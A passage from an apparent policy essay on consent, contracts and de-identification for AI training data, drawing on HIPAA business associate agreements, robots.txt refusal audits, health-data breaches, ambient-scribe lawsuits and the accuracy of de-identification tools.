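Audits of these signals give very different numbers, depending on which sites they count. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the million most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot, as did 25.2% of the top thousand. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million ordinary and popular sites in five European countries and found that the share refusing AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, which rarely records sites that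 block its crawler. A random sample from the Slovak registry showed that such a list misses about a third of the refusals.

Lawenda also identified who wrote each refusal by matching the files to the templates of web platforms. Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, accounts for 78% of the Czech refusals. Its default setting refuses AI training, and the refusal appeared on nearly all of the sampled shops within a few weeks in August and September 2026, apparently through one software release. On platforms that refuse by default, 60% to 95% of sites refuse, compared with at most 2.1% on platforms where owners have to switch the refusal on. That gap resembles the one between the two groups of Australian mothers. Earlier research suggests that a few GP practices in England had likewise opted out all their patients by default. Whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own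 decision is still an open legal question.

The web also has a form of consent bias. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, whose 2026 results Lawenda summarizes, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If crawlers comply, the corpus loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation. In the Australian trial, by contrast, better-educated people were more likely to consent.

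It is harder to measure whether crawlers comply with refusals than to count the refusals. Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their own institution's websites over 40 days and tracked how 130 self-declared bots responded. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely read the file. Because the study covers one institution, it cannot give a compliance rate for the whole web. Bots that disguise themselves probably comply less. Blocking crawlers at the network level is more effective because it does not depend on their cooperation.

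### Asking chatbot users

In August 2025, Anthropic told users of its consumer products that it would train on their new and resumed chats if they allowed it. The permission switch in the notice was already on. Users who left it on also let the company keep those chats for five years instead of 30 days. By then OpenAI was training on consumer ChatGPT conversations by default, though users could turn this off with a switch labeled "Improve the model for everyone". It excluded business customers unless they opted in. OpenAI could still train on a conversation if the user rated an answer in it, even if they had switched training off.

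These settings are opt-outs, whatever the companies call them. A HIPAA authorization would need a signature, a list of purposes and an end date. Under the GDPR, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, so in Europe a company with such a default has to rely on another legal basis, usually legitimate interests. The companies' defaults favor collection, unlike Shoptet's, which favors refusal. If people leave these settings alone as often as the Australian mothers ignored their letters, a company's choice of default largely determines how much conversation data it gets.

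### Two ways a refusal gets lost

Suppose the sister of the woman with epilepsy describes the seizure on a parenting forum and gives the woman's first name and home town. The woman has no account there, and only the forum's owner can edit its robots.txt file, which he may have left as the hosting company wrote it. She asks him to block AI crawlers. He hesitates because he wants the forum to appear in AI search results, but eventually he blocks them all. By then another member has quoted the post on a site that allows every crawler, and a developer collects it from there. Every crawler complied with the robots.txt file it read, yet the woman had no way to refuse on her own behalf. A robots.txt file applies only to a web address, whereas an English patient's opt-out is attached to her NHS number.

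The other failure occurs when a refusal comes after the data has been copied. Suppose Common Crawl copies the forum in January. A developer downloads the archive in March, filters it, trains a model in May and releases it in September. In October, the forum's owner blocks CCBot and GPTBot. The crawlers stop fetching new pages, but the January copy is still in the archive and in the developer's filtered dataset. The model does not change, and removing one page's influence from it would be difficult and hard to verify.

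*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined two subsets of a public image-and-text training set. In the smaller one, it found 1,689 items from sites whose robots.txt files fully barred a crawler called anthropic-ai. That is a tiny share of the 1.1 million items examined, mainly because few of the sites named that crawler at all.

### The next training run

Developers can reply that a refusal still matters because it can apply to the next training run. The health rules give people little more protection than that. Revoking an authorization does not undo a finished study, and opting out under the European Health Data Space does not affect earlier permits. UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers, asks researchers to stop using the records of people who withdraw, but it cannot unpublish papers that used them. Similarly, under Anthropic's 2025 terms, a user who turns off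 training keeps past chats out of future runs but not out of runs that have already begun.

I think the reply is sound for models that a company replaces every few months and then retires. It is weaker for an open-weight model, which anyone can keep using for years. It also fails if the developer trains the new model on text generated by the old one, since memorized details could pass between them. And it only works if developers check their stored data again before each training run. A robots.txt file does not make them do that, because crawlers read the file only when fetching pages.

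In England, organizations must check a register of patients' choices before any use of data that the national opt-out covers. NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* explains that each choice is stored against the patient's NHS number and stays there, even after death, unless the patient changes it. UKHSA's *Approval standards and guidelines upholding objections under the national data opt out* describes how the public health agency checks the register through a secure NHS England service.

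A register for training data would need two kinds of entry. Site owners would enter web addresses, with the date, the scope of the refusal and whether a person or a platform's default had set it. People described on a page would enter the page or the passage itself, because the web has no equivalent of the NHS number and a name like "Sarah, Leeds" would match thousands of strangers. The register would also have to detect near-copies of the passage, or it would miss the quoted post in the example.

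A list of passages that people want removed would be very sensitive, so developers should not receive it. Instead, they could submit their corpus, or digital fingerprints of its documents, to the register's operator and get back a list of what to delete. But people can only object to pages they know about. Meeder and Doerr (2025) argue in *Our Theater of Anonymity* that individual consent is seldom feasible for very large health datasets, and that researchers should engage the communities affected. An epilepsy charity could, for example, register an objection for the patient forums it runs. That would help people on the forums but not the woman whose sister wrote about her elsewhere.

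### Permission for each source

Opt-in is not feasible for public web pages, and the most the health model offers is an opt-out backed by a register. A legislature would have to decide whether a platform may opt out for its customers by default. I would allow it as long as the platform tells them, because including their pages by default also decides for people who never chose.

Owners of licensed archives often have account records and e-mail addresses, which a crawler lacks. A forum could ask members before selling their posts and delete the posts of those who refuse. The license should then require the developer to apply later refusals before each new training run. A newspaper can do the same for its writers, but not easily for the people they wrote about.

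Conversations with AI products are the best candidate for a real opt-in that states the purposes and an end date, as an authorization does. Participation might fall to something like the 21% in Australia, and the users who agreed would be unrepresentative. That is less of a problem here than in vaccine research, because a company can pay people to write the kinds of conversations it lacks. But a user's consent does not cover a friend whose illness the user asked about.

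Paid contributors can sign something close to an authorization when they take the job. A broker that sells personal data should have to produce each person's permission, and many probably could not. California's Delete Act instead lets residents send one deletion request to every registered broker, and since August 2026 brokers have had to check the state's list of requests every 45 days. The request does not recall data that a broker has already sold to an AI developer.

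## Binding vendors by contract

Data that a broker has already sold are hard to recall because the buyer never promised anything to the people whose data it bought. Hospitals also pass records to outside companies, but a business associate agreement (BAA) holds those companies to certain promises. Several large AI companies already sign BAAs with health care customers.

### What the vendor promises

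HHS's *Sample Business Associate Agreement Provisions* (2013) lists ten terms that a BAA must contain and suggests wording for them. The most basic term states what the vendor may do with the PHI. The parties can list the permitted purposes or allow whatever the work in the service contract requires. The second option is quicker, but the limit is then only as clear as the service contract. The vendor promises not to use the PHI for anything else unless the law requires it.

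Most BAAs also include HIPAA's exception for the vendor's own "management and administration". The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) noted that the Privacy Rule does not define that phrase and that HHS had given surprisingly little guidance on it.

The vendor must protect electronic PHI as HIPAA's Security Rule requires, for example by assessing the risks to it and controlling who can open it. It must tell the hospital about any use that the contract does not allow. It must report a breach within 60 days of discovering it, or sooner if the parties agree on a shorter deadline. The hospital then has to notify the patients, though it can pay the vendor to send the letters.

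The contract also requires the vendor to open its books to HHS on request and to help the hospital give patients copies of their records. That second duty may not cover everything the vendor holds. According to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, a Washington judge ruled in one of the first such cases that audio from the exam room is administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. Patients who suspect that a vendor has misused a recording may therefore be unable to get it.

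If the vendor hires a subcontractor that will see PHI, the subcontractor must accept the same restrictions. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy all the PHI it still holds "in any form", if feasible. Otherwise, under the regulation that Bricker Graydon reproduces, the contract's protections apply for as long as the vendor keeps the data, and the vendor may use it only for the purposes that make returning or destroying it infeasible.

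That fallback could matter a great deal for AI. If a vendor trains a model on identifiable charts and the model memorizes some of them, the vendor cannot extract those charts and return them, so it would have to destroy the model or keep it under the contract's limits. The sample agreement does not mention models, and vendors can easily avoid the question by de-identifying the charts before training.

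### Permission to de-identify

HHS treats de-identification itself as a use of PHI, so a vendor may do it only if the BAA allows it. HHS's *May a health information organization (HIO), acting as a business associate* adds that the vendor may then use the de-identified data for any purpose, subject to other laws. Law Insider's *Common use of De-Identification Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from several real agreements that lets the vendor de-identify "any and all Protected Health Information" and states the parties' understanding that the result is no longer PHI under the agreement.

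This sentence can undo most of the others because the vendor's promises apply only to PHI. Once the data are de-identified, the vendor no longer has to keep to the agreed purposes, report leaks, bind its subcontractors or destroy anything. It could delete every recording when the contract ends and still keep de-identified copies indefinitely.

A hospital can prevent this. HHS suggests that the parties specify whether the vendor may de-identify PHI, how, and what it may do with the result. A hospital could allow de-identification only to improve the note-taking service it is buying, and forbid the vendor to sell the data or train general-purpose models on them. But if the vendor broke a limit on properly de-identified data, the hospital would probably have to sue, since OCR has no authority over data that HIPAA does not cover.

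Vendors can fairly argue that their products need such data. Software that transcribes toddlers badly will improve only if it learns from recordings of toddlers, and no single clinic has many. Patients at every hospital that uses the software benefit from the improvement. This is a good reason to let a vendor use the data to improve the same service, but it does not justify a clause that allows any use. The argument also depends on de-identification concealing the speakers, which is harder to ensure for free conversation than for a table of test results.

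### From the hospital to the model provider

Suppose the neurologist treating the woman with epilepsy uses an AI note-taking service. A phone on the desk records the visit. The note-taking company transcribes the recording and sends the transcript to a large cloud company, whose language model drafts the note. The neurologist corrects the draft and files it in the chart.

Three organizations have now handled the story of her seizure, under two contracts. The hospital has a BAA with the note-taking company, which has another with the cloud company. The hospital has no contract with the cloud company and may never have heard of it. The subcontractor clause protects the hospital, because the note-taking company cannot give the cloud company permissions it does not have itself.

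The definition of a business associate is broad enough to cover most companies of this kind. ZwillGen (2016), another law firm, describes HHS guidance under which a cloud company that stores encrypted PHI is a business associate even if it has no key and cannot read the data. A company that holds only de-identified data is not a business associate, and HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified* confirms that the Security Rule requires no safeguards for such data.

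The note-taking company could therefore send the identifiable transcript to the cloud company under a BAA, and send a de-identified copy to another host, without a BAA, to train its own model. Even if the cloud company has promised not to train on anything it receives, that promise does not bind the note-taking company. A hospital that checks only the model provider's terms would miss the relevant contract, which is its own agreement with the note-taking company.

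Notice of a breach has to go back along the same chain. If the cloud company discovers a theft, it has up to 60 days to tell the note-taking company, which has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, which has up to 60 days to tell the patient. Under these limits alone, the patient could lawfully hear about the theft six months later. But the law also forbids unreasonable delay at every step, and it counts discovery by a vendor acting as the hospital's agent as discovery by the hospital.

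Morgan Lewis' *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026) advises health organizations to make sure their BAAs cover every company in the chain, including hosts, and to watch for the de-identification permissions now in many vendors' contracts. It also advises against letting anyone train general-purpose models on PHI. The firm advises the industry and has no obvious reason to overstate the danger.

### How well vendors have kept their promises

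Vendors account for a minority of large breaches but most of the people affected. HHS's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* covers 663 breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 500 people. Business associates reported 106 of them (16%), which affected 206.9 million people, or 85% of the total of 242.9 million.

Most of that 85% comes from one attack, the largest breach of the year, which affected about 192 million people. HHS describes the victim as a clearinghouse, but HHS's total for all clearinghouses is only 226,822 people, so HHS must have counted the attack under business associates. (A clearinghouse is a covered entity, but it is also a business associate when it processes claims for a hospital.) Without that attack, vendors' breaches account for about 29% of the people affected.

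The 16% is also too low because hospitals often report breaches that happened at a vendor. James Moore's *Healthcare Data Breaches Exposed Record 275 Million Patient Records*, from an accounting firm, places 30% of the 2024 breaches at business associates. These figures can't show whether BAAs reduce breaches, because HIPAA requires every such vendor to have one, which leaves no comparison group. They do show that vendors concentrate risk. Even excluding the largest attack, the average vendor-reported breach affected about 142,000 people, roughly twice the average for health care providers.

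The clearinghouse was Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes insurance claims. The HIPAA Journal's *Nebraska AG’s Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare Survives Motion to Dismiss* describes how intruders entered in February 2024 through a remote-access service that did not require a second proof of identity. They stole the data, then locked the company's systems. The company paid a $22 million ransom to have the stolen data deleted, but one of the criminals kept a copy and took it to another gang.

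Change first gave OCR a placeholder figure of 500 people affected, then raised it to 100 million, 190 million and finally 192.7 million. It began sending letters to customers only in June 2024. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2025) notes that OCR took the unprecedented step of announcing its investigation before Change had reported the breach. OCR had published no findings by January 2025. A Nebraska judge has since allowed that state's own lawsuit to proceed.

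Change also could not always tell which organization the lost data had come from, because a clearinghouse does not always receive the name of the hospital or insurer behind a claim. In New Hampshire, 188,183 of the 655,282 people affected had to be told that their data came from an "Unidentified Covered Entity". The HIPAA Journal calculates that if the same proportion holds nationally, about 55 million Americans could not learn which organization had given Change their records. Each of those organizations should have had a contract with someone in the chain, but the contracts did not ensure that the data stayed labeled with its source. AI developers face a similar risk, because they usually know even less about where a document came from.

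The case of MMG Fusion, a Maryland company that sells software to dental practices, shows how a vendor's silence can keep patients from learning of a breach. According to HHS (2026), an intruder entered its systems in December 2020 and took the names, contact details, birth dates and appointment times of about 15 million people. The data appeared on the dark web. MMG did not tell the dental practices, so they could not tell their patients. OCR began to investigate only after someone complained in January 2023.

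The settlement, which OCR announced on March 5, 2026, required MMG to pay $10,000, less than a tenth of a cent per person affected, and follow a corrective plan for three years. OCR said it had considered the company's finances. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* shows that an executive of a successor company signed it in June 2025 and that MMG did not admit liability. MMG had to give OCR a list of the affected practices within 30 days of signing, four and a half years after the theft.

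Other penalties against vendors have also been modest. The HIPAA Journal's *OCR Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Data Breaches in 2024* lists $80,000 from Elgon Information Systems, which provides medical records software, and $90,000 from Virtual Private Network Solutions, a hosting company. OCR can also punish a vendor's customer, as when it fined Providence Medical Institute, a physician group, $240,000, partly over a BAA. States sometimes get more. Law360's *Medical IT Co. Makes Data Breach Deal With Conn., Mich., NJ* reports a settlement of up to $10 million over a breach that affected 13.3 million people, somewhat fewer than MMG's breach did.

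### Project Nightingale

Besides breaches like these, in which outsiders stole the data, patients may object to what a vendor does with a health system's permission. In November 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that Ascension, a large Catholic health system, had been sending Google the records of patients in 21 states under a plan called Project Nightingale. The records included names, birth dates, diagnoses and lab results. At least 150 Google employees could see much of the data, which covered tens of millions of people. Neither the patients nor their doctors had been told.

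Google was moving Ascension's records to its cloud and designing AI software that would suggest changes to patients' care. Both companies said that they had a business associate agreement (BAA) and that the work complied with HIPAA. Google said that it could use the data only to provide services to Ascension and would not combine them with data from its consumer products. The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) opened an inquiry but has announced no penalty. Three senators, including Bill Cassidy, also questioned Ascension. Cassidy later introduced the health privacy bill that the Senate is now considering.

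If the companies described the contract accurately, the work counted as operations and Ascension probably did not need to tell anyone. The patients did not sign the BAA, could not read it and had no say in choosing Google. The harder question, which only the two companies and OCR could answer, was whether Google was building software for Ascension or using Ascension's patient data to develop a product for other hospitals.

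### The Abridge lawsuits

Patients have raised the same question about Abridge, a company whose software records medical visits and drafts the notes. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA, which only the government can enforce, so they have turned to other laws. None of the claims below has been tested at trial.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego in November 2025. He says a clinic recorded his July appointment without his consent and that he found out by reading his notes (Becker's, *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*). The suit also alleges that Sharp falsely documented that patients had agreed (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to its recording.

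Patients of Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other California systems, filed a similar suit in federal court in April 2026. Alston & Bird notes that Abridge is not a defendant, although the complaint repeatedly mentions its servers. The firm also warns hospitals that complying with HIPAA is not a complete defense, because the claims rest on state and federal wiretapping laws and on California's medical privacy law. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a comparable suit in Pittsburgh under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

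The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, reported in late November 2026, is the most relevant to training. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes the claims of a parent whose two children were treated there, including for mental health. The parent says the hospital sent recordings to Abridge's servers and Abridge used them to improve its products. The complaint argues that this turned a family's private disclosures into "raw materials" for AI. It also alleges that staff did not properly ask parents for consent and sometimes did not mention the training. WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) quotes the claim that nobody told the family the tool was listening.

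The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools comply with HIPAA. If the BAA lets Abridge de-identify recordings and use the result, and Abridge de-identified them properly, training on them would not violate HIPAA even if no parent knew. The parent could still win under another law, particularly if the recording itself was unlawful. Much will depend on the text of the contract, which the families have probably never seen.

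### What AI companies promise business customers

The conversations that an AI company stores for a business customer are the training material most similar to PHI held by a vendor. The customer signs a contract, often has its own duties to the people in the text, and can switch to another provider. A law firm that uses an AI product to summarize a client's divorce papers is in much the same position as a hospital that shares PHI with a vendor.

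The main protection is a contract term that bars the vendor from training on the customer's data. OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google Cloud make similar promises in their commercial terms. The provider may still keep the text for a time, usually to investigate abuse, and OpenAI's standard period has been 30 days.

Under a zero-retention term, the provider stores neither the question nor the answer after processing a request, with exceptions such as when the law requires storage. Providers generally offer this term only to customers they approve, and not for features that need storage, such as saved files.

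In May 2025, the judge in The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that consumers had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had no logs of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A court order, a hacker or a change of policy can undermine a promise to delete data, but none of these can recover text that the provider never stored.

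Zero retention is stronger than the BAA's duty to return or destroy data at the end of the contract, but the AI companies' terms are weaker than a BAA in other respects. The customer usually cannot inspect the provider's systems and has to rely on reports by auditors the provider hires. The terms also have no general equivalent of HHS's right to inspect a vendor's books. The provider is also not directly liable to a regulator for breaking each term, although the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers.

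A legislature could add both powers without changing the rest of the contract. It should also define customer content to include de-identified copies, because otherwise a provider could train on those copies without breaking a no-training promise. The promise should apply to every company in the chain, since many businesses buy AI through an intermediary such as the note-taking company.

Consumers do not get these terms by default and have no hospital to negotiate on their behalf. A statute could set minimum terms for consumer accounts, as HIPAA does for patients by requiring hospitals to obtain the ten terms from their vendors.

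### Archives and commissioned work

The owner of a licensed archive can write the same clauses into the license. It can limit how the developer uses the data, require the developer to report leaks, bind the developer's contractors and demand deletion when the license ends. When Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for allegedly scraping its site, it said its licensees, including Google and OpenAI, had to respect users' deletions and were automatically notified of them. Anthropic disputed Reddit's claims. If Reddit described its licenses correctly, they give a person who deletes a post more control over their data than a HIPAA patient has, because the developer must respect the deletion while the contract is still running.

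An archive owner also has weaker reasons than a hospital to insist on such terms. It owes no general duty of confidentiality to the people in its articles, and it earns more if the developer can do more with the archive. Owners are likely to bargain hardest over price and copying. A clause protecting people in the articles, such as a man whose divorce appears in a 1994 court report, would reduce the owner's income without benefiting it, so a legislature would have to require one. The license should also state whether the developer may keep using a model after the license ends, since deleting the archive will not remove what the model has learned.

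For commissioned work, the contributor can be a party to the contract. But developers often hire contributors through a staffing or data-labeling company, and in that case the subcontractor clause is as useful as it is in health care. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, had left thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Some contained contributors' private email addresses. The clause would require the labeling company to protect contributors' details and tell contributors about a leak.

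Contracts offer less protection when data comes from a broker. A broker and a developer can sign an agreement with every clause in the HHS sample, but the broker can pass on only the restrictions it has accepted. If the broker collected the data without promising anything to the people described, it has no promises to pass on to the developer.

### Web pages and the missing first duty

Public web pages present the same problem on a larger scale. A BAA works because the hospital already has a duty to the patient, and each contract passes part of that duty to the next company. The parenting forum where the woman's sister described her seizure owes the woman very little. Common Crawl copies the forum without signing anything. A curator downloads the archive and releases a filtered version under a license that allows almost any use. By the time a developer trains on the post, three organizations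 have handled it, and none has made the woman a promise that it could pass on.

A developer could still sign a contract with its data supplier, and many do. Such a contract can protect the developer if someone sues over copyright, but it does not create a duty to the woman.

A legislature could create the missing duty by making crawler operators and dataset hosts responsible for the people in their data. The direct liability of business associates is a precedent. A company that handles PHI for a hospital is a business associate because of what it does, even if it never signed a BAA. A legislature could likewise define a "dataset custodian" as anyone who collects or distributes web text at scale for training. In the EU, the GDPR already places duties on anyone who decides why and how to process personal data, which can include a crawler operator. It also requires them to have a contract with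 any company that processes the data on their behalf.

Legislators would have to limit the statute to duties that a custodian can carry out. Common Crawl, for example, cannot notify everyone mentioned in two billion pages, but it could accept removal requests, keep a list of those who download the archive, and require them to apply later removals and pass on the same terms. A host that distributes thousands of datasets could do this more easily than a volunteer who posts one.

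Requiring hosts to identify their users would hurt open research. Anyone can now download Common Crawl's archive without giving a name, and historians, linguists and small developers rely on that. Some hosts would close their archives to the public, while the largest companies could keep crawling the web themselves. A legislature could reduce these effects by exempting small extracts and applying the same duties to companies that crawl for their own use.

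Enforcement is the more serious problem. HIPAA applied to MMG directly, and a federal office had the power to punish it, yet the dental practices heard nothing for years and the company paid $10,000. A custodian may be a volunteer project in another country, with no office and little money, and copies of its dataset may already be on thousands of computers. The statute would work best against the few large crawlers and hosts that most developers depend on, and against the developers themselves, whom a regulator can find. It would come too late for copies already in circulation.

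## Removing identities from records and text

Most of the rules described so far no longer apply to a hospital's records once it de-identifies them. Both of HIPAA's methods for doing this, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, leave a small risk that someone could still identify a patient.

### Safe Harbor

Safe Harbor is mainly a checklist. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* lists 18 types of identifier that the holder must remove, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

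- names;
- places smaller than a state, and dates more exact than a year;
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or license numbers;
- vehicle identifiers such as license plates, device serial numbers, web addresses and internet protocol (IP) addresses;
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs;
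- any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The holder must also remove parts of identifiers, such as a patient's initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number. The holder may keep the names of doctors and nurses.

The rules let the holder keep some detail in dates and ZIP codes. "January 1, 2009" becomes "2009". Any age over 89 becomes "90 or older", and the holder must also generalize a birth year that would reveal such an age. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Otherwise the holder replaces them with 000, a rule that covered 17 areas based on the 2000 census.

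The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. HHS defines this as "clear and direct knowledge". A hospital has such knowledge if a record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or describes a multiple birth that the hospital knows the press covered. Reading studies of how researchers re-identify records does not count as such knowledge, because HHS wanted the method to be simple and does not expect hospitals to assume that every recipient can do this. However, a hospital that never looks for revealing details is unlikely to know of any.

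Suppose the neurologist's note about the woman with epilepsy reads like this invented example:

> Laura Whitcomb, 34, ZIP 05641, record no. 4471902. Seen March 12, 2026 by Dr. Osei. Stopped levetiracetam in week 9 of pregnancy. Seizure March 3 while driving the school bus, no children aboard. Sister Jean (802-555-0143) will drive her to visits.

After the hospital removes the listed identifiers, this remains:

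> [Name], 34, ZIP 056, record no. [number]. Seen 2026 by Dr. Osei. Stopped levetiracetam in week 9 of pregnancy. Seizure 2026 while driving the school bus, no children aboard. Sister [name] ([phone]) will drive her to visits.

The hospital has removed or shortened seven identifiers, but the note still describes a pregnant 34-year-old in central Vermont who had a seizure while driving a school bus. Parents on her route could probably name her. If the hospital knows that a local paper reported the incident, it must also remove the mention of the bus. If it doesn't know of any such report, it could argue that the note meets Safe Harbor, since many people drive school buses.

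### Expert Determination

Expert Determination replaces the checklist with an expert's judgment that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. HHS does not require the expert to hold any particular degree, but OCR can ask to see the written analysis.

The expert first considers what the recipient could look up. A birth date is riskier than a blood glucose result because it never changes and appears in public registers next to a name, while glucose results vary and few people outside a hospital have a list of them with names. Combinations of details matter most. HHS cites estimates that birth year, sex and a three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents, while a full birth date, sex and a five-digit ZIP code single out more than half. The price of the lookup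 also matters. In HHS's example, North Carolina's voter list is free and Wisconsin's costs over $15,000, so the same health data may be riskier in North Carolina.

Next, the expert checks how many people share each combination. In a dataset with a group size of k, every record matches at least k people on the details a recipient could look up. Someone who traces a record to its group has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right person. To make the groups larger, the expert can delete details, make them less exact or alter them slightly, for example by changing each age by up to two years.

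The rule sets no minimum group size (k) and no number for "very small" risk. Many experts use a minimum of 11, which matches the Medicare agency's ban on publishing counts of 10 or fewer patients. The European Medicines Agency has used the equivalent figure, a maximum risk of 0.09, for clinical reports it publishes. Experts often accept smaller groups, such as five, when the recipient signs a contract and keeps the data secure.

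The bus driver is probably in a group of one. An expert could widen her age to "30 to 39" and change "the school bus" to "a vehicle", but a researcher studying epilepsy among professional drivers would lose the most useful fact in the note. The expert could instead approve a fuller version for a university team that signs a data use agreement. That finding would not cover posting the note on a website, because the expert assessed the risk only for that team. Some experts also give their findings an end date, since new sources of names appear over time.

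### How well software finds identifiers

Hospitals have too many notes to edit by hand, so they use software that marks likely identifiers and then masks them or replaces them with realistic substitutes. With substitutes, a real name that the software missed is harder to spot. Evaluators report recall (the share of true identifiers that the software finds) and precision (the share of its removals that were identifiers).

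De-identification software often finds a smaller share of identifiers, a measure called recall, when it moves to a different hospital. Posada, Datta and Desai (2026), in *TIDE 2.0*, tested their tool on 1,381 notes from Stanford, where they developed it, and 1,304 from another institution. They counted an identifier as found only if the tool covered at least 80% of it and labeled it correctly. Recall was 88% at Stanford and 77% at the other institution. For hospital names it fell from 79% to 39%, perhaps because the tool had learned Stanford's local vocabulary. When they instead measured the share of identifying characters the tool caught, under any label, the figures were 99% and 95%.

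De-identification software can also protect some patients less than others. In *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on hospital notes with American-style names, addresses and phone numbers. The model found 99% of such identifiers in new notes, but only 75% to 83% when the team replaced them with Mandarin, Spanish, Hindi, French or Bengali ones. Training on a mixture of styles raised the share found above 99% for all five, so a hospital can largely fix this problem if it checks for it.

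Larger language models tend to find more identifiers, but they still miss some. In *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), none of four large models found more than 66% of the locations in the Stanford notes. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) combined a large model with older kinds of detector. The combination missed only 10 of 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes, but nearly half of what it removed was not an identifier. Burkin developed the tool being tested, and the notes came from one hospital and contained realistic substitutes for the real identifiers.

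These scores depend on people having correctly marked every identifier in advance. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, using 100 cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital in which three trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The language models removed another 414 items, which would normally count as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged them all to be real identifiers. They were mostly local terms, such as abbreviations for the hospital, building names and operating-room codes.

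The team then corrected the labels in the ten notes with the most disagreement. One model's measured recall on those notes dropped from 97.2% to 84.7%, although its output had not changed. Because the team chose the notes with the most disagreement, the drop does not show how wrong the labels were overall. HHS does not require hospitals to remove providers' names, so people could dispute counting some of the local terms. But Palacios and colleagues have a good reason to count them, since a named clinic, a rare cancer and a date may together identify one child.

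Removing too much also does harm. For *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a physician and a computer scientist reviewed a sample of 500 wrong removals from each of several tools. In American discharge summaries, 50% to 89% of the wrong removals changed clinical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result, compared with 3% to 18% in referral letters from Alberta. Physicians rated most of the changes in both sets as serious. A researcher who receives the scrubbed notes may not be able to tell that anything is missing.

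Even good software leaves many identifiers behind in a large collection of notes. For example, a million notes with 7.4 identifiers each, the average in the Stanford notes, contain 7.4 million identifiers, and software that finds 99% of them misses 74,000. At 20.9 identifiers per note, the average in the other institution's notes, it misses 209,000. If the misses fell at random, about 7% of the notes in the first case and 19% in the second would still contain at least one identifier. Many of the missed identifiers would be dates, which reveal little alone, but the misses are likely to be more revealing than average because software usually finds dates more reliably than places or local codes.

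### The Australian scans

Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), had to decide whether imperfect de-identification was good enough for training AI. I-MED, the country's largest medical imaging network, had given patient data to Annalise.ai, then its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED shared a little under 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of reports without telling the patients or asking their permission. The OAIC opened inquiries in September 2024, after press reports.

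I-MED argued that it did not need patients' consent because the data no longer identified anyone. It had searched the records with text-recognition software, turned names, addresses and ID numbers into codes, shifted dates at random and grouped unusual values together. It had also blacked out text within or near the edges of each scan. Its contract required Annalise.ai to store the data securely and barred it from trying to identify patients or passing the data on. Annalise.ai reported a very small number of cases in which personal information remained in the data, and the companies deleted or de-identified it.

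On July 31, 2025, the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the inquiries without action. Kind accepted that some risk of re-identification remained but found it low enough that the data were no longer personal information. OAIC staff had found nothing identifying in the samples the companies supplied. I-MED Radiology's *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* describes the sharing as in line with best practice, but the OAIC wrote that its report was not an endorsement and that it could still open an investigation.

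Under HIPAA, I-MED's method would have needed an expert's approval, because codes derived from names generally fail Safe Harbor. An expert may approve such codes if the holder keeps the key secret. Like Expert Determination, the Australian decision rested partly on who would receive the data and what they had promised. It would therefore be a weak precedent for a developer that publishes its corpus or takes its data from websites that never coded or grouped anything.

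### What developers filter from a corpus

Developers of general-purpose models describe their filtering much more briefly than I-MED did. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported that it removed websites likely to contain large amounts of personal information. OpenAI says in its model documentation that it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information in training data. Neither company published recall figures, so outsiders can't tell how much remains.

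The documentation for public datasets is more specific. Hugging Face's FineWeb, a widely used collection of web pages, replaces email addresses and public IP addresses. Dolma, a corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, masks email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and drops pages that contain more than five of them. These filters cover two or three of the 18 Safe Harbor types. They detect items with a recognizable format, so they would leave the sister's forum post unchanged, including the first name, home town and seizure.

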